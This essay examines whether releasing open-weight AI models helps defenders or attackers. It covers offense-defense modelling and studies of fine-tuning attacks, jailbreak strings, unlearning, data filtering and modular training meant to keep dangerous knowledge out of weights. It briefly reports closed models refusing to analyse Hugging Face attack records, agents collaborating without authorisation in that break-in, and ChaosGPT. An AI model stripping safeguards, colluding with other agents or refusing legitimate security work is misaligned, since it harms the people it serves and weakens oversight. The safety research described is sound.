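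Both sides also stand to profit from their own advice. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and is preparing to list on the stock market (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Free competitors could reduce its margins. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denies that this was ever his goal. Money doesn't explain every signature, since Google and OpenAI also signed and they too sell mostly closed models. But signing committed them to little, and neither joined the alliance that Nvidia launched three days later, whose members agree to develop and share security tools (Shivam, *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*).

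### Finding a flaw, fixing it and getting the fix adopted

The letter's safety case relies heavily on a comparison with open-source software. Scrutiny makes software safer when someone finds a flaw and fixes it, and the people who run the software adopt the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this works well for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically over the internet. Attackers would also probably have found the flaw themselves, so publishing it helps them little.

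Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking whether these conditions held. In 2019, OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages over several months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. One of them objected to the delay, arguing that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. That month gives the software's maker time to write a patch, but nobody could have protected readers from fake news in a month.

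Whether the comparison holds for open weights depends on where the flaw is. If a security team uses an open model to find a hole in a hospital's booking system, the flaw is in ordinary software, so the maker can write a patch and the hospital can install it. The open model has helped, and it makes no difference that nobody can recall its weights.

It is harder to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more when the flaw is in the AI model itself. Openness does help people find such flaws. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes an attack that researchers developed on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Access to the weights let them automatically generate strings of characters that make a model obey a harmful request when added to it. The same strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The research therefore exposed a weakness that the developers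 of closed models needed to know about, but attackers could learn about it too.

Fixing a flaw in a model is harder than fixing one in ordinary software, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer has to train the model further and hope that the change lasts. Even if it does, nobody who downloaded the model has to install the repaired version, and people who use it to write malware will keep the old one.

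If public scrutiny reveals that a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, the hospital will want the repair. Scrutiny can therefore make open models more reliable for honest users, but it does little about misuse of a model that is already out. It can still help by warning the developers of later models.

Honest users may not update either if the remedy takes a lot of work or means giving up something useful. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from locksmithing. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which landlords find useful. Few landlords would do that, so publishing the method mostly informed burglars. An organisation that has fine-tuned an old model is in a similar position, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired one.

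### Who gets the capability sooner

None of this undermines the letter's second argument, that defenders need comparable models, because that argument is about how people use a model and doesn't depend on whether anyone can repair it. It does assume that attackers will get such models anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this assumption into a calculation. A state agency or a large criminal group that can't download a model may steal it, train a copy on its outputs, or buy access through an intermediary. A small hospital's security team will do none of these. Withholding the weights may therefore delay the hospital longer than the criminals.

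Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year of obtaining an adequate substitute. If λ is that rate, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is also the share of the capability that a release adds for that group, because the rest would have arrived anyway. Commey's baseline uses illustrative numbers, not measured ones. Sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders have a rate of 0.70, which means about 1.43 years. Opportunists, who would use a dangerous model if it were free and easy to get but won't go looking for a substitute, have a rate near zero.

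| Group | Added by release, one year on | Added by release, two years on |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 100% | about 100% |

Release gives defenders more than it gives sophisticated attackers, as the letter's signatories would expect, but opportunists gain the most. If a given amount of capability did as much harm in any attacker's hands as it did good in a defender's, the attackers' gains after one year would total 139, against the defenders' 50. If opportunists were only a tenth as dangerous, because most are incompetent, the totals would be nearly equal, at 49 against 50, even before counting any permanent loss from weights that nobody can recall.

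So the answer depends on how much harm opportunists can do, which nobody has measured. It is one of six quantities Commey lists as unknown, along with the time each side needs to find a substitute. When he varied his assumptions, every policy, from strictly hosted access to weights with minimal restrictions, came out best under some of them.

Opportunists may become more dangerous as models improve. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A person who could not have followed a technical paper in 2020 can now ask an AI model to do the work, so better models bring more people into that group. Some still lack the hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run its Kimi K3 model, although someone can rent those or wait for a smaller model. Removable safeguards also help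 a little. In Commey's model, they deter some casual attackers, but sophisticated ones remove them.

Defenders could also get strong models without a public release. A closed developer could verify the identity of a hospital's security team and give it access with fewer filters. This works only if the team has access when it needs it. In July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack records, and the company used an open model on its own machines instead.

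*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling in which experts increasingly expected AI to favour attackers in hacking, at least in the short term. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) contrasts AI agents, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves, with older machine learning, which mostly helped defenders spot unusual activity. But agents could also test the defences of the many organisations that can't afford professional testers. Attackers now find these organisations the easiest to break into, so they would benefit greatly.

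### Weeks for a patch, years for a vaccine

Defenders gain little from a model until they have used it to put protections in place. This takes weeks in some fields and years in others, so whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on the field.

One way to help them is to let selected defenders use a model for a while before the public gets it. Commey points out that this head start is useful only if they finish their defences before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, so that they need 1/μ years on average, and let τ be the length of the head start. If attackers find a substitute at rate λ, the chance that the defenders are ready in time is

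$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Take a head start of one year, attackers with Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, and three invented response times.

| Average time to put the defence in place | Chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|
| One month (a patch that installs itself) | 93% |
| Six months (a patch that each customer must test first) | 64% |
| Three years (a new vaccine, made and distributed) | 19% |

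A year's head start is therefore very valuable for automatically updated software, but much less so for vaccines. Even if the public release never came, the chance for vaccines would rise only to 26%, because the attackers would find their own substitute.

Much of cybersecurity belongs in the middle row. AI models can find flaws and draft patches quickly, but people still have to check the results, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights don't remove this cost. A cheaper model may even raise it. As an invented example, suppose a strong closed model reports 100 possible flaws at $10 each and half are real, while a free but weaker open model reports 400 at $1 each in computing costs and a tenth are real. If an engineer charges $200 to check each report, the closed model finds 50 real flaws for $420 each and the open one finds 40 for $2,010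 each. An open model can still save money in a narrower job, such as sorting reports before an engineer sees them, and it can work on private code that a company isn't allowed to send to anyone else.

Once a patch exists, someone still has to install it. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that verifies flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who run critical infrastructure. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has not yet published anything about how quickly those flaws are fixed.

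In biology, models can do least to speed up the slowest parts of defence. A better model may design a candidate vaccine in a day, but it can't finish a clinical trial in a day or build the factories. Amodei fears that capable models could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, showed this. Regulators did authorise the first of those vaccines in less than a year, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Vaccines for some other viruses are harder to develop. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which still has no vaccine.

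Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less worried. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), he points out that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. This is fair evidence about motives, but for most of those decades the work also took considerable skill, and a good model would remove that obstacle. He would change strategy if harmful examples appeared, but that would be too late for open-weight models already released.

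His best suggestion is to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, since physical goods are easier to control than knowledge. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would do part of this, and it works before anyone falls ill, so the long wait for a vaccine matters less. Screening makes open weights less dangerous, but it doesn't support the claim that open weights help defenders, because a DNA company can screen its orders with ordinary software whether or not anyone publishes a frontier model.

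### Who holds the power

Zuckerberg worries most that one company, government or AI system might become too powerful for anyone to oppose. He calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety". If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity. He thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where leading AI companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

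A court makes each side answer the other, so a better lawyer for the defendant cancels out a better lawyer for the plaintiff. Hacking is partly similar, since attackers and defenders can search the same software for the same flaws. Biology is different because nobody can stop a pandemic by releasing a second virus.

Zuckerberg also relies on more than equal access. He expects defenders to win because they will have more computing power to run the same models, and in some cases better models. He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished models. This would give defenders a head start, much like the one in Commey's calculation. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that giving everyone the same model at the same time would not be enough.

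Much of Zuckerberg's plan doesn't involve open weights. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta released the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, alongside the essay and promised a version of a larger one. But most people would use Meta's AI through free hosted services, and those who wanted more would bid for computing power in an auction. The commentary site Serious Insights, in *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, objects that "access is not power". Someone who relies on an agent that Meta runs still depends on Meta.

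If hosted access can spread power, as Zuckerberg evidently believes, it can also do so when other companies provide it. A law could require the owner of a closed model to serve all customers on equal terms, give notice before withdrawing a model, and submit to outside audits. Countries regulate electricity companies in roughly this way. But this depends on a government that enforces the rules fairly, and some people want open weights because they don't trust governments to do so. A newspaper that runs an open model on its own computer can keep using it even if the government and the AI company both want to cut off its access.

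But the newspaper doesn't need the best model for that purpose. Customers who can switch to a model six months or a year behind the frontier can leave a closed supplier that raises its prices or starts reading their documents. Having a decent substitute also reduces the danger of a few points of failure. So the case against concentrated power is a strong reason to have good open models, but a much weaker reason to publish the most capable ones immediately.

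Open weights do less to prevent the concentration of power that most worries both chief executives. Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, perhaps in secret, and use it for conquest or repression. Zuckerberg fears that a company will keep its best model to itself. In both cases the danger comes from a model that its owner chooses not to release, and other developers' open models would help only if they were nearly as good. This is a reason to release the weights of the most capable models, but only if releasing them wouldn't itself cause a disaster.

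### Safety research and loss of control

The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating AI safety as a matter of who has power instead of whether people can control the systems at all. For people who worry about an AI takeover, the effect of open weights on that risk could outweigh everything else.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a LessWrong forum post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, tries to weigh both sides. Its author estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Covid killed around 30 million people, and the author thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale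 by a little over 0.1%. That alone gives about 30,000 deaths a year, so the rest of the estimate has to come from a somewhat higher probability or from pandemics worse than Covid. The author stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

The author nevertheless concludes that such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they might make a takeover less likely. With the weights, researchers outside the AI companies can study what happens inside a model, retrain it as they like, and work with a version that never refuses. The public would also see for itself what AI can do. The author estimates the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed, by a takeover or other causes, at perhaps 20%.

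With about 8 billion people alive, a 20% risk means 1.6 billion expected deaths. An open release that lowered this by one part in 16,000 would prevent 100,000 of them, which is why someone with these beliefs would accept terrible harm for a small improvement in safety research. But if the release raised the risk by the same proportion, it would add 100,000 expected deaths to that harm. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on whether open weights make a takeover more or less likely, and the post does little to defend its judgement on this.

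Commenters on the post doubted the benefit. One reported that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep their largest models closed and still get most of the research benefit by publishing small ones. The author replied that researchers would use bigger models as the tools improved, but accepted that further open releases might turn out not to matter. Giving outside safety researchers better access to closed models would do less harm than 100,000 deaths a year, and the post concedes that it would also make the benefit of open weights much smaller.

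Even the author doesn't recommend these releases, but advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against them, partly because open weights are popular and the fight would take a lot of resources. The author thinks open release probably becomes harmful once models can speed up AI research by about half, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Closed models may not be far from that point. In late July 2026, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

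Past that limit, there is no good plan for open models. Most research on controlling AI assumes that whoever runs a system wants to keep it under control, and an AI company has at least some interest in that. Among the thousands of people who download a model, some won't bother to control it, and a few will deliberately let it run out of control. In 2023 an anonymous developer built an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing because the model behind it was too weak, but somebody would probably try the same with a stronger one.

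Closed models may give a few months' warning, but governments can use it only if the company notices the danger and reports it, even though reporting may lose it money. Experts then have to agree that the evidence is serious, and governments have to restrict open releases worldwide before open models catch up. People can also improve older open models after release. In early 2025, researchers taught an ordinary open model to reason through problems at length by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 worked examples, so a model that was harmless when released may not stay harmless.

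Zuckerberg would also rely on competition here, expecting many AI agents with different owners and goals to keep each other in check. That may work if each agent serves its owner, but this assumes that people have already solved much of the control problem. Agents that escape their owners might cooperate. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, as Commey summarises it, found that the company's agents had collaborated without authorisation. Those agents came from one company, so this is weak evidence about rival systems, but it is a reason not to base a safety plan on their rivalry.

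A more modest hope is that the most capable systems stay with developers who can control them, and help find and contain the uncontrolled ones. The controlled systems would also have far more computing power than a model running on stolen or rented machines. This could work even if many careless people had open models, provided the controlled systems stayed well ahead.

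## Experiments on safeguards built into the weights

A developer can't monitor a model that runs on other people's machines, so a safeguard for an open-weight model has to be part of the weights and keep working after other people alter them. Researchers have tried training models to resist tampering, deleting dangerous knowledge from finished models, and keeping that knowledge out of the training data. The last approach has worked best by a wide margin, but so far only on small models and mainly for biology.

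### Why refusals are so cheap to remove

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in the weights, including the chemistry behind a nerve agent recipe. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of such late changes as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Because the chemistry is already there, someone who wants to undo the refusals only has to change how the model responds, which takes few examples and little money.

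In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals withstand tampering. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, the attack that made one model most compliant also cut its general knowledge score from 59% to 18%, leaving it of little use to a criminal.

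All 21 models, including five with added defences, scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on each. The undefended models of 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a few tests, models of 32 and 70 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to help.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less, so a hospital that adapts a model to its paperwork may accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

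### Training against simulated attacks

A developer can try to stop fine-tuning from removing safeguards by attacking its own model this way before release and adjusting the weights until the attack fails. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called TAR that automates this process.

1. Take a finished model and add an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its answers about dangerous biology.
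2. Attack a copy by fine-tuning it on dangerous text for 64 steps. In each step, the training program shows the model a small batch of text and changes the weights slightly.
3. Measure how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained.
4. Return to the original and change its weights in the direction that would have made the attack less successful, while keeping its behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.
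5. Repeat 750 times with varied attacks.

Written as a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{danger}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{2}\,L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

The first term, averaged over the simulated attacks, is large when attacked copies of the model become dangerous. The second is large when the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. The two λs set how much each term counts.

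The success of these safeguards depends heavily on how the developer measures danger. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker had recovered by the end. They got much better results by training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. The first attempt is an early sign of the approach's main weakness: a model can learn to defeat the attacks used in its training without becoming hard to attack.

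The experiments tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the dangerous material itself. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The table compares TAR with no defence and with RMU, a method for deleting knowledge.

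| Subject | Defence | Ordinary questions | Dangerous subject before attack | Dangerous subject after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Hacking | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Hacking | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Hacking | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR did far better than RMU under attack, but it substantially lowered the model's scores on ordinary questions, by an average of 10.6 percentage points across biology, chemistry and hacking. The scores after attack are averages over all the attacks, whereas a real attacker would keep trying and use whichever one worked. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute, and some unusual settings, were more successful than the other attacks. Their version for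 protecting refusals was weak even in their own tests. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran case studies of several safeguards that other researchers had claimed were durable, and cautioned against "over-reliance" on them in their current state. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, inventors of defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences last only a few hundred steps when other people attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

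Hossain and colleagues also tested the published TAR model. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored only 18% on the general knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues measured whether the model complies with harmful requests, not what it knows about biology, so their test doesn't directly check TAR's best results.

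They also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models of about 8 billion weights. Four left the average harmfulness score within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models that already had safety or chat training. Two others nearly destroyed the Llama models' general abilities and still left them harmful after attack. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

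The defences did better against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. With careful tuning, one of them cut the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that fine-tunes a model on messy data avoid weakening its safeguards by accident, but it gives no protection against someone trying to remove them.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) points out that these defences are built on the assumption that an attacker must teach the model something harmful, although it usually contains a good deal of harmful knowledge already. Simpler, well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

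### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then trains it further. The most direct method makes the model worse at predicting the text it should forget. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of such text. A method known as task vectors uses subtraction. The developer overtrains a copy of the model on the unwanted subject, treats the change in the weights as the model's knowledge of that subject, and subtracts it from the original:

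$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta-(\theta_{\text{overtrained}}-\theta)$$

After any of these, the model does badly on questions about the subject. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer express it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning erases knowledge or only hides it. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. They then tested the model on other facts from the same subject, chosen so that nobody could guess them from the first set. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy, so a model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly before unlearning would answer about 70 after the attack. Since the fine-tuning didn't supply those answers, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

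They also suspect that some tests make unlearning look more effective than it is. In these tests, researchers teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, which may be easier than removing something the model learned in pretraining.

Attackers sometimes don't need any of the forgotten material to restore a model's knowledge of it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the biology knowledge returned. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined six unlearning methods and found that they tend to either let the knowledge come back when the prompt emphasises the right keywords or make the model forget far more than it should.

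Özcan and colleagues count unlearning among their main hopes for safe open weights, but they call such approaches "early-stage and technically demanding". That description is too favorable to the methods that researchers have attacked so far.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested how much harder this makes an attack. Their example was biology related to weapons.

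Their filter worked in two stages. First, a simple program searched the training data for key terms that a language model had taken from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and passed the filter. The rest went to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to separate worrying documents from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. A stricter version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the key terms, between 8% and 10% of the total.

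O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on standard tests of reading, common sense and knowledge outside biology.

The filtered models' dangerous knowledge was hard to measure because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. This weakness also affects other studies that used the full set, such as TAR. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version.

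The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defences in the study. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for each. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is the data, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

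That would stop most amateurs from retraining a filtered model themselves. But if a state or a well-funded group retrains one and the result becomes public, anyone can download it for free. Filtering also adds little protection while people can get an equally capable unfiltered model from the same website.

Filtering also failed as a safeguard in a test that required no retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each drawn from the summary of a biology paper, and put the summary in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well because the prompt contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

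How serious this is depends on how much of the work is finding the right text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can look up the answer may not need the model. But the test gave the model a page that contained the answer, while an amateur planning an attack wouldn't know which of thousands of papers to read or believe. *Open Technical Problems* notes that experts search the web better than beginners, and models with knowledge of a subject may likewise search better than models without it. If so, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge would still be much less useful to a criminal, even with a search engine, than a model that has it. Nobody seems to have tested this with a large model.

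O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go further than filtering by planting wrong beliefs in the models. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then trained on the results. They found no convincing benefit over filtering, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a dangerous procedure depends on precise facts found in few documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Filtering may therefore help against biological and chemical weapons, but it probably won't help much against scams and harassment. Even for technical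 knowledge, the result depends on how the filtering is done, and one version had no useful effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Modules that a developer can delete

In his July 2026 statement answering the open letter, Amodei mentioned "promising methods" for making open weights safer and gave one example, research on modular training by the company AE Studio and Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents this research and its method, called GRAM.

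A language model consists of many layers, and a large share of its weights sits in blocks inside those layers. GRAM adds several smaller blocks, or modules, beside each of the usual ones, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer's blocks is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where *h* stands for the numbers that pass through the layer, *E* for a block, and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

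During training, labels on the data determine which parts of the model learn. When the training program reaches a virology paper, it switches on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the rest of the model only half the time, so most of the knowledge specific to virology collects in the module. On ordinary text, the program updates the core and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, a developer can remove the knowledge in the virology module by deleting it. The developer could then publish the rest of the model and keep the full version for vetted customers.

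Roland and colleagues trained a model of 800 million weights on web text, scientific papers and code, and gave it four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for any specialised body of code. They measured each subject by how well the model predicts text about it, and expressed the result as a fraction of an ordinary model's training:

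$$\text{compute ratio}=\frac{\text{training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well}}{\text{the ordinary model's full training}}$$

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts the subject as well as an ordinary model does halfway through training.

Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, as might happen in practice, deletion worked better than filtering, and the ratio for the deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb unlabelled text on its subject too, whereas a filter lets that text into the whole model.

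The ratios don't show whether a dangerous ability has gone. A model can predict much of a virology paper using only general English and scientific conventions, so a ratio of 0.60 may be compatible with very little virology knowledge or with enough to be dangerous.

The attack on the stripped models was also tiny, at 512 passages or about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many tokens. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, and far better than an unlearning method that this small attack mostly reversed. But Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge. A larger attack is especially worth trying on GRAM because the core of the model was trained on half of the virology batches and so retains some knowledge of the subject.

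GRAM's main advantage for open weights may be that developers can wait until after training to decide what to leave out. A developer that filters its data has to decide before pretraining begins, and has to start again if tests months later show that the finished model is dangerous. With modules, it can test the whole model, then choose what to publish. It also needs only one training run, whereas filtering would need a second to produce an unrestricted model for vetted customers. Both differences shorten the time needed to prepare a safe release. Roland and colleagues got similar results in most tests with a simpler design, training a model on filtered data and then attaching a small add-on for each subject.

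*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding some of the weights undermines the purpose of open release, and proposes giving trusted users a secret key that unlocks the restricted abilities. The objection is fair, because a university that wants to study the virology module would have to ask for it. But if the key is much smaller than a module, most of the restricted ability must already be in the public file, and the safeguard fails once somebody recovers that ability without the key. Withholding the module avoids this risk because the public file doesn't contain it.

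### Larger models, and hacking

The largest model in these filtering and modular experiments had 6.9 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many, and it is no longer among the best open models.

There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger ones fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subject. They suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones also learn facts found only in specialised documents. The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew, making the attack relatively smaller. Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest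 sizes, and they attribute one anomalous result at 5 billion weights to their settings.

Other considerations suggest that filtering could work less well for larger models. Filters miss some dangerous text, and they miss more of it in a larger training set. Suppose 0.1% of all text is dangerous and a filter misses 1% of it. Then 5.5 million dangerous tokens get through from a training set of 550 billion, and 150 million from one of 15 trillion. The larger number is about half as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. These tokens would be scattered among harmless text, which should make them less effective, but larger models also tend to learn more from each example. A capable model may also work out missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems* cites experiments in which models pieced together knowledge that no single training document stated, but it lists whether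 dangerous abilities can arise this way in practice as an open question.

This matters most for hacking. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires reading code closely and working out how it handles unusual input, which good programmers also do when fixing bugs. A developer could remove every article on hacking from the training data and still have a model that finds security holes, because it learned to program. A pathogen's properties, by contrast, had to be discovered in a laboratory, and a model that hasn't read about them can't easily deduce them.

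The experiments don't contradict this. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers and was tested on how well the model predicts such papers. Apart from Lisp, the code stayed in the core. TAR's hacking results come from multiple-choice questions, and neither study had a model try to break into anything. Removing Lisp shows that a developer can remove one programming language and leave the others, but attackers and defenders use the same languages on the same programs. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

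An AI agent that attacks software can also read that software, much as the biology models could read the summary in their prompts, so it can make up for much of the knowledge it lacks. If a developer managed to remove the hacking skill, the hospital's security team would lose it too. Safeguards in the weights are therefore unlikely to do much against hacking, and safety will depend mostly on how quickly people patch software and who gets the most capable models first.

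### The evidence that would settle most

*Open Technical Problems* lists 16 unsolved problems, from cleaning training data to tracing models after release. Its survey of published reports suggests that few developers are working on the problems discussed here, or at least that few report doing so. The survey covered ten of the most downloaded text model families from 2025. Reports for six of them mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only IBM's report on its Granite models gave the subject its own section. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had published tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model, and no report for any of the ten mentioned training models to resist tampering.

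The most important question is how hard it is to attack a filtered model. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so nearly all the protection has to come from the difficulty of getting the training data. Nobody knows how good that data must be. Filtering would be only a small obstacle if a few hundred pages from a public library were enough, but it could keep amateurs out for years if an attacker needed the unpublished experience of people who have worked with pathogens.

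Whether a large model trained on filtered data can find or work out the information that was removed matters nearly as much. Better unlearning algorithms seem less urgent to me than either, since so many existing ones have failed in the same way.

To address both questions, researchers could train a model close to the frontier in two versions, with and without the dangerous subject. They would give an outside team a realistic budget, a search engine and freedom to retrain the restricted version. Beginners would then attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and the researchers would compare how much each version helped them. Normally, only a large AI company could afford to train two such models, and private developers have little incentive to pay for it. GRAM could produce both versions in a single training run.

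## Tests developers run before releasing weights

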